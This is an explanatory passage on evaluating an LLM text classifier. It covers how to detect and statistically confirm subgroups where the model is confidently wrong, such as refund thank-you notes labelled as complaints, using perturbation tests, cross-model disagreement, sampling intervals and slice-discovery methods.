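Edits to the prompt can reveal a preference for one label. Replacing the message with a blank one, as described earlier, takes the fewest calls, and a dozen are enough for the whole inbox. The shop should use several blanks, because the model may give an unusual result for one of them. A moderate preference isn't necessarily a fault, since one label may be more common.

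Reordering the options measures the effect of their position. Suppose a message has log-odds of 2.94 for COMPLAINT when that option is listed first and 2.34 when it is listed second. Averaging the two gives 2.64 and cancels the position effect, which adds 0.30 when COMPLAINT is first and subtracts 0.30 when it is second. Testing both orders on every message would double the shop's number of calls, but a sample of messages is enough to show whether position matters.

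Renaming the labels tests whether the word COMPLAINT has too much influence. The shop calls the labels A and B, defines both in the prompt, and runs the test again with the letters swapped so that a preference for one letter cancels out. If the thank-you messages now get the right label, the old name was probably overriding the shop's definition, much as familiar label names did for Mistral-7B in tests by Mishra and colleagues. If the labels are still wrong, the cause is more likely the message or how the model interprets the definition.

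As with the blank message, a model that relies on "refund" can pass the reordering and renaming tests too.

### Asking a second model

If two models label a message differently, at least one is wrong. A second model can therefore expose an error that the first repeats every time, unless both make the same mistake.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine this idea with resampling. Their method, developed at MIT and other institutions, needs only the text of the answers. They measure how similar a model's answers are to each other ($\bar s_{\text{own}}$) and to the answers of a group of models ($\bar s_{\text{group}}$):

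$$\text{AU} = 1-\bar s_{\text{own}},\qquad \text{TU} = 1-\bar s_{\text{group}},\qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU}-\text{AU}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the variation within one model. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the extra disagreement between models, and total uncertainty (TU) is the two combined.

For the shop, the similarity of two labels is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model answers COMPLAINT 95% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so AU is 0.095. If other models answer COMPLAINT 25% of the time, their answers match the shop's model with probability 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.275. TU is then 0.725 and EU is 0.63, a clear warning. If the other models also answer COMPLAINT 95% of the time, EU is zero.

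Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so both methods used ten answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models for six of the tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of the models | One model resampled (AU) | With other models (TU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58–71% | 0.582 | 0.733 |
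| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 93–97% | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 91–97% | 0.742 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | 50–65% | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 35–69% | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65–80% | 0.533 | 0.557 |

Two of the three largest gains rest on very few errors. Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, so a model with 95% accuracy made only five mistakes. The evidence from HotpotQA is firmer because every model made at least 29 mistakes on it. Across all tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

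Among the most confident answers, the 5% with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty (AU), wrong answers had higher epistemic uncertainty (EU) than correct ones, so other models helped detect errors that resampling had missed.

Disagreement can also make correct answers look uncertain when they come from a model that is more accurate than the others. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and EU alone had an AUROC of 0.346 for it there, well below chance. Adding EU to AU lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

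The gains may not carry over to a classifier with two labels. Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU works best when correct models agree on one answer and wrong models give different answers. In the shop's inbox, each message has only one possible wrong label, so wrong models always agree with each other.

### How often models make the same mistake

Shared mistakes can be rare on open questions. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. However, an open question has many possible wrong answers, and Tan and colleagues counted a match only if the larger model also gave the same wrong answer every time.

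Models share far more mistakes when they choose from a list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

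Models can choose the same wrong option simply because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models and still found shared failures. On a scale where 0 means chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 for pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the most different pairs. The study measured this similarity by how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

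This correction makes sense for comparing pairs of models, but it removes some of the agreement that matters to the shop. If the word "refund" leads every model to wrongly answer COMPLAINT, a second model won't expose the error, regardless of why the models agree.

The closest evidence for a two-label task comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models have the same error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

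$$P(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{first wrong}) = e+\rho(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.08$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this is 0.60. A second strong model would disagree with only 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

A weaker second model's mistakes tend to differ more from the first model's, but it also makes more of them. Six frontier models averaged 89% accuracy and five small open models averaged 66%, with an error correlation of only 0.07 between the groups. The table below uses these averages to estimate what each kind of second model would reveal.

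| Second model | First model's errors exposed | Cases with disagreement | Share of disagreements where the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Much weaker | 57% | 35% | 18% |

The weaker model exposes more errors, but staff would have to check about a third of all cases, and the stronger model would be right in most of them.

Adding more models has limited value. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges by the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same correlation, adding models eventually stops reducing the group's error rate. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared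 with 90.5% for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. Some of that correlation is automatic, because each model's error is the distance between its forecast and the same outcome.

Shared errors can come from the reference labels or the definitions, as with the documents that a Gemma and a Llama model misfiled in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck statements that all four models got wrong, about ten times as many as they expected by chance. In 24 of them, such as "You are human garbage", the target was an individual or a group that HateCheck does not protect, so the models were applying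 a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's.

### Which test reveals which error

The table compares the tests by the cause of the error. The last row assumes ten samples per message and edits to 30 messages.

| Cause | Resampling | Edited messages | Blank inputs, reordered or renamed labels | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is undecided | Yes | Only by chance | No | Often |
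| A misleading word in the message | No | Yes, if someone suspects the word | No | Only if the second model ignores the word |
| A preference for one label | Rarely | No | Yes | Only if the second model lacks it |
| A misleading heading above the message | No | Yes, if the edit removes the heading | Yes, if the blank input keeps the heading | Rarely, because both models read it |
| A labelling rule that the model reads differently | No | No | Sometimes, after renaming | Only if the second model reads it as the shop does |
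| Calls for 10,000 messages | 100,000 | 120 | About 12 for blank inputs | 10,000 |

Resampling is the most expensive test and the least likely to catch the refund error. The shop would do better to start with blank inputs, then edit messages from the groups with suspiciously uniform scores. A second model is most useful when nobody suspects a particular word, because staff can read the messages on which the two models disagree.

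## How many labels are needed to find and confirm a failing subgroup?

Editing messages can show that the word "refund" drives a label, but measuring how often the model is wrong requires correct labels from people. Many teams already collect such labels by sending every answer below a confidence threshold to staff. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages that all score 0.95, a threshold of 0.90 misses all 375 mislabelled thank-you messages. If another 1,000 messages score below 0.90 and 30% of their labels are wrong, staff will correct 300 errors without seeing any from the failing group. These corrections would also make poor training examples, because they include no thank-you messages.

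Checking the least certain of the confident answers doesn't solve the problem. When Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on pictures of cats and dogs, it did worse than a search that used each new label to decide where to look next.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose staff label a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 messages. They should find about five errors, as expected from a score of 0.95, so the overall error rate won't reveal a problem. But about four of those errors will be among the roughly five thank-you messages in the sample, and only about one will be among the other 95 messages. The sample will include at least three misclassified thank-you messages 73% of the time, so anyone who reads the errors side by side has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

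Smaller groups are harder to notice. If the thank-you messages made up 0.5% of the inbox instead of 5%, a sample of 100 would have only a 31% chance of including at least one classification error from that group. The shop would need about 800 random labels to expect three such errors.

Once someone suspects the thank-you messages, staff can sample only that group. Twenty labels should show about 15 errors. Even five labels would show three or more errors 90% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if the group's error rate were 5%.

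Showing that a group's error rate is low takes more labels than showing that the group is failing. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ randomly chosen labelled items is $(1-e)^n$. Ruling out an error rate of $e$ or more at 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 0.05. For $e = 0.05$, that takes 59 error-free items, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29, and 1% takes 299.

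A group with an acceptable error rate can easily fail this test. The model mislabels 1.3% of the other 9,500 messages, so a sample of 59 from that group will contain no errors only 46% of the time. If the shop instead checked 93 messages and allowed one error, the test would still rule out a 5% error rate, and the group would pass 65% of the time.

### Intervals for small samples

A report on a small sample should include an interval for the true error rate. The familiar formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this works badly for small samples. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. For an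 observed error rate $\hat e$ in $n$ labels, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat e+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table compares the two formulas on samples the shop might draw.

| Sample | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 100 messages | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 4 errors in 5 thank-you messages | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
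| 15 errors in 20 thank-you messages | 56% to 94% | 53% to 89% |
| 0 errors in 20 messages | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |

The normal interval includes an impossible error rate in the second row and has zero width in the last. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also gives zero width in the last row, because every resample of 20 correct labels contains only correct labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100 and reports no statistics for samples under 15. By that standard, 15 errors in 20 messages can be reported as a result, but four errors in five messages are only a reason to collect more labels.

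The Wilson interval is two-sided, so it is slightly stricter than the 59-label rule, which only sets an upper limit. With no errors, the interval's upper end falls below 5% at 73 labels.

### Stratified sampling

In a stratified sample, staff divide the messages into groups and label a set number from each. With a random sample, they would need to label about 400 messages to include 20 thank-you messages, whereas a stratified sample lets them draw those 20 directly. The shop could reuse the groups from the check for uniform confidence and begin with any that the check flagged.

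The overall error rate must then weight each group by its share of the inbox. Suppose staff find 15 errors in 20 thank-you messages and 1 error in 80 other messages. The raw error rate is 16%, but the weighted rate is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.0125 = 4.9%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample of 100.

More elaborate methods use a second model to choose each item to label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found that this second model can be smaller than the one under test and doesn't need updating as labels come in. These methods use fewer labels to measure a model's overall performance, though, and you couldn't see the failures on thank-you messages from an overall figure of 5%, however precise.

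### Can a language model supply the labels?

A second language model could label all 500 thank-you messages cheaply, but it makes errors too. Arawjo uses a correction called prediction-powered inference, which estimates the second model's bias from a small sample of human labels. Suppose the second model flags 40% of the 500 labels as wrong. In a sample of 25 messages, staff find 19 wrong labels, and the second model flags only 10 of them. The 9 it misses are 36% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 40% + 36% = 76%.

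The correction removes the bias, but it saves human labels only if the second model's judgments match people's closely enough. Arawjo advises a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the two sets of judgments. In this example it is 0.21, so the shop would do about as well with the 25 human labels alone. The correction is still needed when agreement is high, because tests on uncorrected scores gave false positives even then in Arawjo's simulations.

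### Searching with a bandit algorithm

Staff may not notice a pattern in a random sample, especially if the group is small or has no obvious keyword. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search that samples more from groups where it has already found errors. It needs only the model's labels and scores and a person, called an oracle, who can give the true label of any item on request.

The search starts with all the items that the model confidently gave one particular label, such as COMPLAINT. It divides them into partitions whose items have similar features and similar scores. Each partition has a short description made up of features that often occur together, such as "contains 'thank' and contains 'refund'".

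The search then treats each partition as one arm of a bandit, a slot machine with an unknown payout. A wrong label pays 1, minus a charge for the oracle's time. After one draw from each partition, the search always picks the partition with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from partition $i$, $n_i$ is the number of labels drawn from it, and $N$ is the total number of labels so far. The square root is large for partitions with few labels, so the search still samples them.

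For example, suppose the oracle has labelled ten thank-you messages and found seven errors, 40 delivery messages and found one error, and one gift-card message, which was classified correctly. If we ignore the oracle's charge, the values are 0.70 + 0.89 = 1.59 for thanks, 0.03 + 0.44 = 0.47 for deliveries and 0 + 2.80 = 2.80 for gift cards, so the search picks a gift-card message next. If that message and the next two gift-card messages were also classified correctly, the value for gift cards drops to 1.41 and the search returns to the thank-you messages.

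Lakkaraju and colleagues also give less weight to old results as the search uses up a partition, because removing errors changes the error rate among the remaining examples. On the cat and dog pictures, the search used many labels on white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and few on white cats, which were included. It did better than either random sampling or a search for pictures unlike the training data.

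It still needed many labels. The budget was 20% of the confident items, which would be 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 messages. The main results also come from decision trees with simple word or image features, so they don't show how well the search works on a large language model's errors.

### Clustering the errors

If the shop already has labelled messages, it can search them for groups without an oracle. This is called slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do it in three steps:

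1. They convert each input to an embedding, using a network that places inputs and text descriptions in the same space.
2. They fit a mixture model, a form of clustering in which each cluster has its own typical embedding, true label and predicted label. A cluster might therefore hold similar messages whose true label is OTHER and whose predicted label is COMPLAINT.
3. They compare the average embedding of each cluster with thousands of phrases and return the closest phrase as its description.

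Domino was tested on 1,235 cases with a known failing group, using photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The Domino paper warns that such a tool can give a false sense of security, because a model may fail on groups the tool misses.

Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorts items by true and predicted label when both were tested on photographs where the model had learned a misleading correlation. That kind of fault is the most like the shop's. For the shop, too, a plain list of the messages wrongly labelled COMPLAINT at 0.95 would show the pattern, because at least three quarters of them are thank-you messages.

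Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for a group that has both high loss and similar members. They link each item to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and give it a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. They then maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

where $l_i$ is the loss on item $i$, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of similarity. A limit on the total weight fixes the size of the group.

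Suppose the group can have four members. A wrong label with 0.95 confidence has a loss of 3.0, and a right one has a loss of 0.05. Four unrelated errors score 12.0. Four thank-you messages that are all neighbours, three of them with wrong labels, have a total loss of 9.0 but also have 12 links. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they score 15.0, so the method selects them over the four unrelated errors.

The table shows how many of each method's ten highest-ranked items belonged to the known failing group, averaged over 886 image tests.

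| Cause of the failure | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subgroup | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong training labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues did not include the simple baseline that beat Domino on misleading correlations, but they did test their method on text, using a small language model that classifies comments as toxic or non-toxic. The model was right on 61.2% of all toxic comments but on only 25.2% of those in the group that the method found. Most of the toxic comments in that group expressed positive attitudes toward minority groups, which apparently led the model to classify them as non-toxic.

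These methods all depend on the labelled data they start from. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that statistical analysis can miss a failure that is rare in the evaluation data. The shop would need about 530 random labels to collect 20 mislabelled thank-you messages. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), clusters formed in embedding space often lack a clear common theme, so more recent methods first tag each item with attributes and then group by tag.

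### Collecting a group by its description

A person who suspects a group still has to find its members. A search for "thank" and "refund" would miss "I got my money back, much appreciated". *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the members. The user enters a description, such as "thanks for a refund already received", and the system turns it into a yes/no question. A strong model can refine the question and label a few examples to accompany it. A cheaper model then answers the question for every item in the dataset.

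They tested this on 26 groups in four text datasets. The best configuration, in which a person edited the question and the prompt included examples, had an average F1 score of 75.9%. At 2024 prices, finding one group among 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

The classifier under test did significantly worse in seven of the 26 true groups than elsewhere. The collected groups, though rough, led to the same conclusion for all seven, with one false alarm. This is probably because a collected group can include many examples that don't belong and still have a high error rate. If only half of the shop's collected messages are really thank-you messages, the error rate in the collection is still 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 1.3% = 38%.

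Staff can also teach a small classifier to recognize the group by confirming which messages belong to it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on toxic comments, selecting for confirmation those the classifier was least sure of. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 confirmations out of a possible 12,504. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred confirmations were enough for groups with distinctive words, such as comments about Christians, but fewer than 1,000 brought little improvement for groups based on readers' reactions. High accuracy can be misleading when the group is rare. If 5% of messages are thank-you messages, a classifier that labels every message as something else is 95% accurate.

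### Do discovered groups lead people to the right conclusion?

Slice discovery usually ends with a set of examples, and a person must work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from another algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on.

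Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. Among the 136 descriptions they could check, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

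Convincing descriptions, those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display, were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. Three students described each group, but all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the algorithms.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. If ten mislabelled messages all mention kettles, a reader could conclude that the model fails on kettles, even if it labels hundreds of other kettle messages correctly.

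### Why confirmation needs fresh labels

When staff check many groups, chance can make a group with a normal error rate look bad. Suppose they label 20 messages from each of 40 groups, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them. Each group should have one error on average, but about three groups will have three or more. There is a 47% chance that at least one group will have four or more, an observed error rate of at least 20%. Another 20 labelled messages from that group would again contain about one error on average.

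Slice discovery makes this problem worse because it uses the labels to define the group. An algorithm can put ten unrelated errors together and report a group with an error rate of 100%. The error rate on those labels is therefore weak evidence of the group's error rate on future messages.

To confirm a group, staff should write down its description before they see any new labels. They then collect messages that fit the description, leave out those used in the search, and label a random sample of the rest without seeing the model's answers. If the model misclassified 15 of 20 sampled messages, the Wilson interval for the group's error rate starts at 53%, well above the 5% error rate of the whole inbox.

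Splitting an existing random sample in half is usually a poor substitute. With 200 labels, the half reserved for confirmation would contain only about five thank-you messages.

Staff should also label messages that fall just outside the description, such as requests for a refund without thanks, and thanks for something other than a refund. If the model classifies both kinds well, the combination of thanks and a refund request is causing the errors. Johnson and colleagues suggest looking for examples that contradict a description, because people tend to look for ones that support it.

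### What to do with a confirmed group

The shop should first check whether its own definition of COMPLAINT caused the errors. If the prompt doesn't define the label, staff can add that a message counts as a complaint only if the customer still wants something put right. Casanova and colleagues found that clearer instructions corrected only about a fifth of very confident errors, so the shop can't assume a new definition will work.

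Examples can show the model where the boundary between COMPLAINT and OTHER lies. A useful pair would be "Thank you for the quick refund", labelled OTHER, and "Thanks in advance for my refund, which is now three weeks late", labelled COMPLAINT. The shop can put such examples in the prompt or, if it has many more, fine-tune the model on them. It should keep them out of any later test.

If neither change works, the shop can send the whole group to staff. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest turning a model off for any part of the data where it makes confident errors. Staff would then read 500 of the 10,000 messages, and the error rate on the messages the model classifies would fall from 5% to 1.3%. The shop would need to recognize the group's messages as they arrive, for example with the yes/no question that Yang and colleagues use. If the question identifies only 80% of them, the error rate would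 be 2.1%.

Lowering the group's scores, as described earlier, has the same effect, and 20 labels are enough for this. From them, the shop can estimate that the model labels between 11% and 47% of the group correctly, and any score in that range is far below 0.90. Switching the group's label to OTHER instead would be right 75% of the time, but the shop would then overlook the 125 customers in the group who do have a complaint.

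After any of these changes, the shop has to test the other groups too. If a new definition corrects 300 thank-you messages but makes 300 other labels wrong, overall accuracy stays at 95%. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, make a similar point about software built on language models. They add that a single failure is also weak evidence of a decline, because a better model can still get some old cases wrong. They therefore divide the test cases into groups and look for those whose performance has fallen.

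The shop could keep about 60 labelled messages for each important group and rerun them whenever it edits the prompt or the provider changes the model. Comparing the results before and after shows which of the model's labels changed. If staff adjust the prompt until the model classifies those messages correctly, they will need a new sample to measure the error rate.
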